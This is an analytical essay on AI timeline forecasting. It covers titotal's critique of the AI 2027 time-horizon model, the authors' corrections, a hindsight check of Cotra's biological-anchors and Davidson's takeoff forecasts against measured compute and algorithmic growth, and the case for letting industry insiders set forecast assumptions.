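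Lifland's target is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Using it instead adds 60% to the time under steady doubling but only 25% on the accelerating curve. The last row is deliberately absurd. An AI limited to 15 nanoseconds of human work would be incapable of anything, but on the accelerating curve it reaches Jurkovic's target just 15 months after an AI that starts at 15 minutes. This happens because the formula gives the first doubling 4.5 months wherever the AI starts, so the 36 extra doublings are added at the end of the series, where doublings are shortest.

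Peter Johnson, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, had reported this before titotal did. He found that the forecast barely depended on the length of task AI could currently do, and argued that the accelerating runs determined the results from the 5th to the 50th percentile. titotal credited a Reddit user, mambo-12345, who had started the simulation with a task length of 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely date in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland at first defended the model, arguing that medians did respond to the starting point. After further tests, he accepted that its behaviour at very short task lengths was probably wrong.

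By December the authors had a better answer. They tie the ease of each doubling to how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at 15 minutes, it should take 5 months at 7.5 minutes. By the same rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling of about 16 years and puts the infinite horizon more than 160 years away. This rule answers the nanosecond objection, but the original code did not apply it.

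The answer does not make the target more important. From the true starting point of 15 minutes, the accelerating runs still reach 10 working years within about seven months of reaching 1.5 working months. Their dates depend mainly on the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction in each later doubling time. With an 8% reduction, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months, and with 15%, after 30. Yet the original model used exactly 10% in every accelerating run. Lifland told AXRP that the team had simply picked a multiplier of 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable.

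The figure clearly should have had a range and a stated reason, and Lifland added a range when he revised the model in May 2025. The value itself was a debatable assumption. titotal also criticized the 15-minute starting horizon for having no range. The authors replied that adding one would change little, and the arithmetic supports this. Doubling the starting horizon removes one doubling from the forecast, which brings the predicted date forward by at most 4.5 months.

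Adding uncertainty can make such a forecast earlier. Suppose accelerating and steady runs each make up 45% of the total, and nearly all the accelerating runs finish before the steady ones. The overall median then lies 5 percentage points into the steady runs, among the fastest ninth of them. If the modeller draws the steady runs' doubling times from a wider range, that fastest ninth finishes sooner and the median moves earlier.

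### Why doublings might get shorter

The main dispute was whether to expect acceleration at all. One of the authors' arguments for it rested on a logical mistake. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training, and Grok 3 only one month after. They thought that allowing for this would strengthen the case for acceleration, but titotal showed that it weakens the case. If companies held older models longer before release, they finished successive models further apart than the release dates suggest, and real progress was slower than the chart implies. The authors withdrew the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and sided with the authors on most points, agreed with titotal on this one in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

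The other arguments are harder to settle. METR had pointed out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. titotal did not accept that horizons should climb to infinity, because an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time. The AI Futures Project answered that the AI only has to match a human on tasks of any length, given the same time and a proportionate share of computing power. The answer depends on whether an advanced AI's success rate levels off above 80% as tasks get longer, which would make its 80% horizon infinite, or eventually drops below 80%, which would make the horizon finite, however large. Lifland thinks it is more likely to level off above 80%. Even so, a horizon could double steadily for years before becoming infinite, as the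 authors concede.

Lifland also argues that long tasks share skills, such as planning, breaking up a problem and noticing mistakes. Someone who can do these over a hundred years of work needs to learn little more to manage two hundred, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many separate pieces of knowledge. titotal replied that AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

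titotal then followed the curve to its far end. With the central parameters, AI would advance from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. Chips, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately, so titotal asked what could cause the jump. Lifland's reply would be that almost no new skill is needed at that stage, which is the very point in dispute.

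Lifland later tried to measure his intuition by estimating how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. No single percentage fits both, so by his own estimates the curve accelerates too fast on short tasks and too slowly on long ones. He regards this as weak evidence, but better than most of what is available, and the acceleration remains a contestable assumption.

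### Judgement in place of a fitted curve

titotal found a different problem in the second model. Its write-up showed a logistic curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, which put the date for matching the best human between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence. No such curve appeared in the simulation code. Each forecaster had typed in a range of dates instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

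titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word on learning that a table in the write-up did list the ranges. The authors noted that the text also gave a reason for departing from the curve, and that two forecasters with different dates could not both have copied them from one fit. They agreed that the write-up was unclear and changed it. The lack of clarity was a fault that anyone could confirm by comparing the text with the code. Whether a forecaster should adjust a fitted curve by judgement is a dispute about method, and Lifland is firmly in favour of doing so.

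The authors' guess for the logistic curve's ceiling was better than the fitted value. Early data seldom determine the ceiling, so they guessed 2.0, a third above the best human score of 1.5. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the curve levelled off almost at once, near 0.5. That cannot be right, because METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. titotal did not believe the result either and offered it as a warning against fitting logistic curves to early data. However, the write-up's claim that the ceiling made little difference was misleading, because the authors had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, the simulated AI would never reach 1.5.

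The parts of the second model were also inconsistent with one another. The forecasters guessed that the doubling time would be about three months, down from 4.5, when AI matched the best human on RE-Bench. They used this figure even for runs in which growth was supposed to be steady. The later step for the gap in handling large bodies of code again assumed three months, although in the accelerating runs the doubling time would by then have fallen to little more than one month. The forecasters liked this analysis and accepted that they should perhaps have dropped RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons.

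titotal declined to judge the gaps themselves, beyond observing that nobody can test guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet. A LessWrong post, *Comments on AI 2027*, was more willing. It argued that such forecasts have a poor record, because people misjudge which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply in the same discussion accepted the warning but pointed out that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real programming. Past surprises are a reason to expect a longer list of gaps, but they don't supply the number of months to add.

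### Six curves through eleven points

titotal's most general objection was that METR's data could not choose among very different futures. METR had 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them.

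| Story | Reaches 1.5 working months | Reaches 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The authors' accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's central parameters | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the faster pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating growth | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
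| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The authors said they agreed with this passage and would have been happy to publish it themselves. It identifies a structural assumption that the 2025 data did not settle and that inspecting the code could not have settled.

METR's November 2026 update put the longest 50% horizon at about a working week. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is near eight hours. That rules out the first two curves, which required 250 hours by the middle of 2026. Eight hours is close to what steady doubling from 15 minutes every four months or so would have produced, and well above what METR's long-run pace would have. It doesn't yet exclude a ceiling at 10 hours or refute the full AI 2027 model, which spread its probability over several curves and many parameter values.

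titotal also thought the models too complicated for so little data. The time-horizon version had about nine parameters, and the second model added around five more. The authors prefer simple models too, other things being equal, but they argued that leaving out an important influence such as AI's help with research would only force them to adjust the answer by intuition afterwards. Mowshowitz leaned towards titotal here. In his review Zvi favoured something like the first model with wider uncertainty, and would have used the detailed gaps only to inform his intuition.

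### How far the corrections moved the dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied within days, in a comment under the critique. They awarded titotal $500 under a standing offer to pay for corrections, and later gave Johnson the same. They admitted that the graph did not represent the model, dropped the argument about release dates, and acknowledged the inconsistencies around RE-Bench. They rejected the idea that a forecast should leave out influences that lack data, and defended their intuitive adjustments and the weight they had put on acceleration.

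The comment originally concluded that titotal's points would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later edited it to say he now thought it plausible that the resulting changes would.

The December response gave figures for the time-horizon model with Lifland's parameters. Correcting the research-speed bug pushed the median back nine months. Addressing all the issues titotal and Johnson had raised, along with a few small improvements of the authors' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

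One undisputed coding error accounts for roughly a third of a 27-month shift. This share is approximate because each change's effect depends on which others the modeller has already made. The remaining changes included both corrections and new judgements. In his May revision, for instance, Lifland raised the chance of eventual acceleration from 45% to around 90% but had it begin later in many runs. titotal found this baffling. Lifland explained that the case for acceleration is much stronger at long horizons than at short ones. This change was part of the response to criticism, but it did not correct an error.

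Other shifts in the authors' views had little to do with the critique. Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, but according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2030. They had kept the story in 2027 because they still thought that was the single most likely year, and because rewriting it would have taken a lot of work. Many readers took the title as the central forecast, so in November 2025 the authors added a correction to the website.

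By December 2025 Lifland had also lengthened his estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, in response to new data. METR's figure a year later was 3.6 months, shorter than his original estimate. Neither revision shows that the original 4.5 was an error. The authors' later dates came from a replacement model, so they do not measure the effect of titotal's review.

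### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal's broadest charge was that people were making life decisions on the strength of a "shoddy toy model". Physicists expect a model to have strong theory behind it or a good record against data before anyone acts on it, and in titotal's view this one had neither. titotal offered no rival forecast. Precise dates would only make people overconfident, the critique argued, and they would do better to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

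The AI Futures Project defended the model by arguing that nobody can avoid guessing when advanced AI will arrive. A student deciding whether to go to law school is betting on whether lawyers will still be in demand in ten years, and refusing to put a number on it usually amounts to assuming that advanced AI is far off. The alternative to a model is intuition alone, and the group preferred to use both. It compared the work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare although no one expects them to predict the war. It also doubted that "extreme uncertainty" gives usable advice, because an equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next 1,000 years and a modest chance within five years are both very uncertain but call for different plans.

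Mowshowitz agreed. He accused titotal of holding a forecast about human institutions to standards that only physics can meet, and wrote that he knew of no better attempt. He thought that even the least bad model available must be good enough to use, and he judged that this one was.

The economist Tyler Cowen drew another conclusion, that claims about AI doom should go through formal peer review. Mowshowitz replied that titotal's critique was the review, and that it had worked. One of his readers objected that most people who would ever read AI 2027 had already read the unreviewed version, which is hard to dispute given how many people saw the site in its first weeks. Mowshowitz had also said that the forecast could err in either direction, but a good point from the same discussion was that a forecast of 2027 made in 2025 could be too early by decades and too late by only a year or two.

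A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* suggested a way to combine the two positions. People who distrust any single set of probabilities can consider a range of them and choose the plan whose worst result across that range is least bad. A model can still help by narrowing the range.

The history of this model partly supports both sides. Titotal could find the nine-month bug because the model was open to inspection, and an intuitive judgement can't be checked that way. But a median of "August 2027" suggested a precision that did not hold up under review. Readers who concluded only that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility would have had less to revise, since even the corrected model gave it a probability of about 30%.

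Lifland partly agreed with the critics about presentation. He accepted that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason for distrust, and that he had probably tuned some of them towards his existing beliefs without meaning to. He hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he feared people would dismiss the forecast as useless. The authors eventually added one, telling readers that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

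### What a physicist could judge

titotal claimed some familiarity with AI but no expertise. The model was only about 300 lines of code. General skill in modelling was enough to derive the infinite horizon, run the calculation backwards, notice that a fitted curve never entered the simulation, and recognise that a published graph came from somewhere else. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, which probably helped. It still contained a few, including the withdrawn accusation about the RE-Bench dates.

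That skill helped less in judging how much harder a year's work is than a week's. titotal called the authors' argument on this weak and underdeveloped, but told readers not to take a physicist's word for it. titotal also offered no numbers for the gaps in the second model, but was less careful elsewhere, expressing confidence that AI could not rapidly improve itself through better software alone. Mowshowitz noted that the post gave no argument for this.

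The authors had little more evidence to work from. Lifland based his estimates of difficulty on his own coding projects, and no one on either side had data on how AI performs at tasks that take a person several years. Experience at a frontier developer might have improved the guesses, but it could not have provided those data in 2025.

Lifland has since said that if AI is becoming better at sustained work in general, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, so the S-shaped curves that METR fits to its results should flatten from one generation of models to the next. He told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet, which outsiders can check against METR's published results.

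## What critics caught and missed in the compute-based forecasts

titotal had to judge the AI 2027 model before anyone could see how its inputs held up. Two older forecasts allow a check with hindsight, because analysts have since measured the growth rates that their authors had to assume. Both forecasts ask when developers will have enough computing power to train human-level AI.

### Six anchors and a date in the 2050s

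Ajeya Cotra wrote the first of these forecasts, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, the framework treats computing power as the key bottleneck to AI progress. This lets forecasters work with a measurable quantity instead of a vague one like intelligence.

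Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³. Nobody knew the figure for transformative AI, so Cotra took six guesses from biology:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while a person grows up | 10²⁸ |
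| Short horizon | A brain-scale network that learns from very brief examples | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network that learns from longer examples | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale network whose every example lasts years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

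Cotra spread 90% of the weight over these anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were too low.

Cotra next projected how much computation a developer could afford as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. She also allowed for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less computation for the same result. She assumed that this would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it had fallen by a factor of between 100 and 100,000. Multiplying affordable computation by the gain from better methods gives "effective compute". The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the initial requirement, and the median date was in the early 2050s.

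Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended this model in 2023 to include a possibility Cotra had left out, that AI would speed up its own development. If a coding assistant does 1% of the work of building the next AI, and its successors do 5% and then 50%, each generation arrives sooner than the last. According to Open Philanthropy's abstract of the report, Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He simulated the transition between the two with an economic growth model in which AI labour adds to human research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that this transition takes about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

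Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, that the feedback loop in Davidson's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* instead reports a median of 2045 over many random draws of the parameters, and the interactive version originally gave about 2040.

### What the critics attacked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the LessWrong forum, objected to the whole approach. As Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022), Yudkowsky thought that counting a brain's operations was no more informative than measuring its power consumption. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used brains to predict human-level AI by 2010, but went wrong by ignoring the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky's objection implied that the method could not supply a date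 at all.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered that he would be interested in a forecast based on power use if there were a reasonable measure of the power used for useful computation. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he also complained that Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions the report explicitly did not make. He had already agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people raised, and argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, that the method was useful for setting limits on the date. This argument supports the method more than the median, which many readers took as a prediction.

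Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's assumption that methods would improve smoothly. He expected sudden new paradigms to make AI much easier to build, and so expected it to arrive earlier than she did. But a missing paradigm could also delay AI by decades, or need more computation than current methods do. Yudkowsky accepted that this was possible but thought new ideas would save time on balance.

People still disagree about whether such a shift has happened. Alexander wrote in 2026 that it had not, and that the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was probably too small a change to explain much of the forecasting model's error. But GPT-5 took only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, by rough estimates, while earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. A forecasting model that counts only training computation would miss much of GPT-5's improvement.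 Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with a sound argument for dates before 2050, which was that either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would look for better ones.

Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", the joke that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. The comparison raised suspicion about the forecaster, but it didn't identify a fault in the model or give a better date. Matthew Barnett tested the law on a collection of past predictions and found the fitted line did not match it well. When Barnett dropped every prediction beyond 2100, a choice he admitted was arbitrary, the match improved and the median prediction was 25 years ahead.

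The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report merely restated an assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue. If that assumption failed, AI would come later or not at all. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the calculation was still useful because it turned this one into a date.

Other critics found the anchors absurd. The evolution anchor counts so many nematode worms that Cotra could ignore all other animals. The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach. These objections concerned debatable parameters, and some implied earlier dates while others implied later ones. Alexander argues that the objections hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the model gives almost the same date with only a middle one.

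That is true of the average, but the gaps between anchors are large. The short- and long-horizon anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, which would take almost 18 years to cross if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If the middle anchor is right, the anchors did little harm because their errors happened to offset one another. Nobody can check whether it is right until human-level AI exists.

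Davidson's report drew criticism in the other direction. At Davidson's encouragement, Trent Kannegieter published a review with five arguments for a later median. Even a careful review can move a forecast the wrong way, and every subsequent revision of the model went in the opposite direction from the one Kannegieter had argued for.

### The growth rates that were wrong

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten applied most of its findings to Cotra's model too. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation. They had ignored that training runs were getting longer, which lets a developer do more computation on the same chips. Their largest mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI found that efficiency had tripled each year.

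Crox estimates that effective compute, which combines physical computation and better algorithms, grew about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model. Algorithms accounted for 1.3-fold of that, which leaves about 1.9-fold for physical computation. The measured figures are 10.7-fold for effective compute and 3.6-fold for physical computation. Alexander's essay at one point gives 3.6 as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected. This looks like a slip, since 3.6 is the measured figure for physical computation alone.

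A simple calculation shows how much each rate matters. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI in Cotra's model as twelve orders of magnitude. At the assumed rate, crossing it takes

12 ÷ log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 30 years

which gives 2050, close to Cotra's median.

| Input | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year | Date after correcting only this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 2036 |
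| Physical computation | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 2038 |
| Both | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Correcting both rates brings the date forward by 18 or 19 years, nearly all of the twenty-year miss Alexander set out to explain. Correcting only the rate for algorithms brings it forward by about 14 years, and correcting only the rate for physical computation by about 12. These reductions overlap, as they did in the toy forecast, so they add up to more than the combined effect. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 57% of the shortfall in growth.

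The calculation is cruder than Cotra's model, which averaged over many possible requirements and did not hold growth constant. It probably also overstates her error on physical computation, because Alexander credits her with predicting the size of 2025's largest training run almost exactly. If so, algorithmic progress is an even larger part of the explanation.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The amount had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra chose a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a simple test, but nobody could yet do so for transformative AI, which might also need progress on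 several problems at once.

The simple calculation gives 2044 if the 16-month figure is left unchanged. Cotra's adjustment accounts for six or seven of the 14 years, and the rest come from the measurement itself. AlexNet's score had become an easy target by 2019. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard targets, and Cotra's model needed the rate at the frontier.

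Changing the assumed rate of efficiency gains alone would not have repaired the model, because Cotra had also capped the total gain from better methods, at 100-fold for the short-horizon anchor. If efficiency triples every year, the gain reaches that cap in just over four years.

Epoch AI's numbers account for only part of the shift in Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, although Alexander writes that they bring the model's date to 2030. The growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², which on its own moved the date to 2032. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's overall estimate, across scenarios from 2026 to 2035, was about 2030. Each change accounts for about half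 of the shift. Crox called the first, which rests on measurements, uncontroversial and the second, which is an assumption, more debatable.

Davidson's main addition has held up better than his growth rates. In February 2026 Alexander wrote that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. By autumn METR thought most of the speed-up it had measured at Anthropic was probably due to AI doing research, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

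The retrospectives show that some inputs were wrong, but they cannot yet show how wrong the final date was. Alexander calls the date twenty years late because he compares it with present forecasts. He helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge of whether those forecasts are better.

### Who had noticed

Cotra was the first person to single out algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any of her model's other three main components, that there was "massive room for judgment", and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

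nostalgebraist quoted the admission, pointed out that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. He was right, but he made the point almost as an aside to his argument about Moore's law. He also offered no better number, and his main argument pointed towards a later date.

Yudkowsky came closer by checking Cotra's model against past progress. Her rate of algorithmic progress implied that methods had become only about 50 times as efficient since 2006. If so, a program using 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the system that first beat a top professional. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false. He saw it as a reason to abandon the model, but it can also be evidence that one of the model's parameters was too low.

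People who replied nearly identified the fault. Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new methods matter because they let the improvement continue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, cited chess data showing that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used, while modern hardware gave an advantage of far more than 1,000-fold. On that comparison, hardware mattered much more. But Christiano added that software looked far more important when the target was 2015's standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it with any realistic amount of hardware.

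A 50-fold gain over 20 years means that the compute required halved every three and a half years, the slowest rate Cotra had used. Christiano's second comparison shows why such a figure can be badly misleading about the frontier, and AlexNet had the same weakness as the 1995 championship. The essential criticism was therefore public by early 2022, though it was made during an argument about something else. Davidson's 2023 model still had software efficiency growing at roughly the old rate.

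Daniel Kokotajlo did act on similar doubts. He praised Cotra's framework but thought her compute requirement was too high and might fall faster than she projected. He recalls adjusting her public spreadsheet one parameter at a time and getting a median of about 2030.

Formal review helped less. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer of Davidson's report said they had closely read the summaries, the mathematical description, the interactive model, and the sections on the gap between partial and full automation and on trading computation in training for computation in use, but had skimmed the rest. Reading this way leaves most of the evidence behind the inputs unchecked, though it is sensible for a very long report.

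Critics were still finding faults in Cotra's 2020 forecast six years later. Cotra had estimated that AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have led to much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. At the growth rate Cotra assumed, a factor of 300 corresponds to about six years. Anyone who read the passage in 2020 could have raised this objection, though the right number can't be worked out from it.

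### What insiders knew

The correct growth rate was not public in 2020. Cotra knew of only one other paper that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, and most of it predated modern AI. Epoch AI did not publish the trends that Crox used until after Davidson's report.

Frontier developers may have had better private evidence, but little of it reached the model. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown also worked there, so the measurement that misled Cotra came from inside a frontier developer. Christiano also told her that Grace's results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even 13 months is much longer than the seven or eight months that threefold annual growth implies.

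Cotra stressed that her conclusions were her own, so the advisers' private forecasts may have been better. Alexander believes that Amodei expected human-level AI by about 2022, though Alexander has not seen Amodei's reasoning. If Alexander is right, at least one insider made a large error in the other direction.

### Where review effort pays

Critics focused mostly on the strangest parts of Cotra's report and on whether anyone should forecast AI this way. They would have learned more by asking how far each input could move the date and how much evidence supported it. Algorithmic progress stood out on both counts. In the simple calculation, halving times of 13 to 36 months, the range Cotra got from Christiano, gave dates from 2041 to 2051.

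An ordinary sensitivity analysis over that range would have shown that the input mattered, but it would have missed the true value, which lay outside the range. To suspect this, a reviewer had to ask whether the evidence measured the quantity used in the model, and notice that the compute needed to match an old image classifier is a poor guide to progress at the frontier. That requires some knowledge of AI but no access to a company's secrets.

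Even a perfect review in 2020 could not have justified a median of 2032. The reviewer could have shown that the rate was poorly supported and that Cotra's downward adjustment was optional, which would have justified a wider range of dates with more weight on early ones. Replacing the guessed rate required measuring progress on language models, so the most useful follow-up would have been to pay for that study.

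## The argument that insiders should set the assumptions

The two researchers whose measurement misled Cotra worked at OpenAI, so in 2020 a job at a frontier developer was no guarantee of a good parameter. The case for trusting insiders is stronger today, because the companies hold back their best models and publish less of their research. It has four steps:

1. A forecasting model's result turns on a few parameters that public data do not fix.
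2. People who have done frontier research have facts or experience that bear on those parameters.
3. This makes their estimates more accurate than other people's.
4. The gain in accuracy outweighs any distortion from self-selection and incentives.

If all four hold, insiders should set the values. Different people defend different steps.

### Who defends each step

The AI Futures Project makes the point about parameters from its own experience. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, the stage at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. They added that people disagree about how much the growth of time horizons should speed up, "in a way that can lead to vastly different predictions".

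They now prefer to start from coding uplift at frontier developers. They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extend that trend to the level of an Automated Coder. For example, an engineer who goes from working 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast has made one doubling, because (uplift − 1) rises from 0.5 to 1. This method avoids the dispute about time horizons, but the companies' own staff are best placed to observe uplift.

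A forecast can depend heavily on who supplies its assumptions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares forecasts from a 2022 tournament with the default inputs of an Epoch AI timelines model. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become between 1.6 and 4.5 times as efficient each year. Forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on past questions, implied 1.2 to 1.6, and those from its experts implied 1.4 to 1.7. Algorithms would become a thousand times as efficient in about seven years at the middle of Epoch AI's range, and in about 21 years at the middle of the superforecasters' range.

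Epoch AI measured threefold annual growth, which falls within its own range but outside the other two. This shows that knowledge of AI can produce a much better parameter, but not that the knowledge has to come from inside a frontier developer, since Epoch AI worked from public data.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that insiders have facts others lack. He says companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and run them with roughly 10,000 times the computing power outsiders use. He thinks the recent acceleration is visible only when those models are counted. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane*, OpenAI made a related complaint that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, while its systems could already do work that took experts hours.

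80,000 Hours calls the heads of AI companies "among the most right about recent progress, even if they've been too optimistic". It guesses that their predicted dates are perhaps only a few years too early. If so, the distortion is small enough for readers to correct.

### Research taste and scarce chips

Research taste is the ability to choose good experiments and interpret the results correctly. It matters to a forecast because an AI that codes very well but chooses poor experiments will waste computing power. The scarcity of computing power also limits progress, and Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for research labour is a guess about how much.

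Daily experience ought to help with both. Someone who runs experiments at a frontier developer sees how often a project waits for chips and how often it fails because the idea was bad. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has to rely partly on what others tell him. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he writes that, as he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which fast engineers with mediocre taste could do. An insider could confirm or correct that from memory.

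But insiders have experience only of past conditions. Nobody has worked at a company with ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips, so an insider who estimates the exponent is extrapolating too. People can also get some of the useful access without a permanent job. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt mentions working as a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models for a research project.

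Outsiders have also begun to measure taste. In April 2026 Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching top experts at getting results out of expensive experiments. That autumn P-Zero Research published TasteVal, which gave 20 AI models eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the level of the human experts with less than half the experimental computing power.

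The 24 experts had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they may not represent the most experienced researchers. The test used problems with quick, easily checked results, so it does not contradict Greenblatt's view of expensive experiments. The models also did not choose which problems to work on, so the test left out that large part of taste.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, cited TasteVal when he moved his forecast for self-improving AI earlier, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He also cited AI results in mathematics that looked creative to him. TasteVal is a public test, so Clark, an insider, changed his forecast partly because of evidence that outsiders could read equally well.

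The test leaves room for dispute about how fast taste is improving. Clark stressed that models' efficiency with experimental computing power had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the same researchers estimated that the quality of the final results doubled only every 14.6 months. A modeller who needs one growth rate for taste has to choose between these figures, which differ almost fivefold, or combine them.

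### What forecasting tournaments found

The best-known evidence against trusting experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he noticed that respected analysts disagreed completely about where the Cold War was heading, so he collected checkable predictions from a wide range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. Tetlock published the results in 2005. The experts did no better than random guessing, as Harford recounts in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*.

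Tetlock later found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, forecast much better than others. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill at forecasting is therefore partly separate from knowledge of a subject. But Tetlock's experts were predicting politics and economics, mostly from public information, so his result is weaker evidence about insiders who have seen their company's next product.

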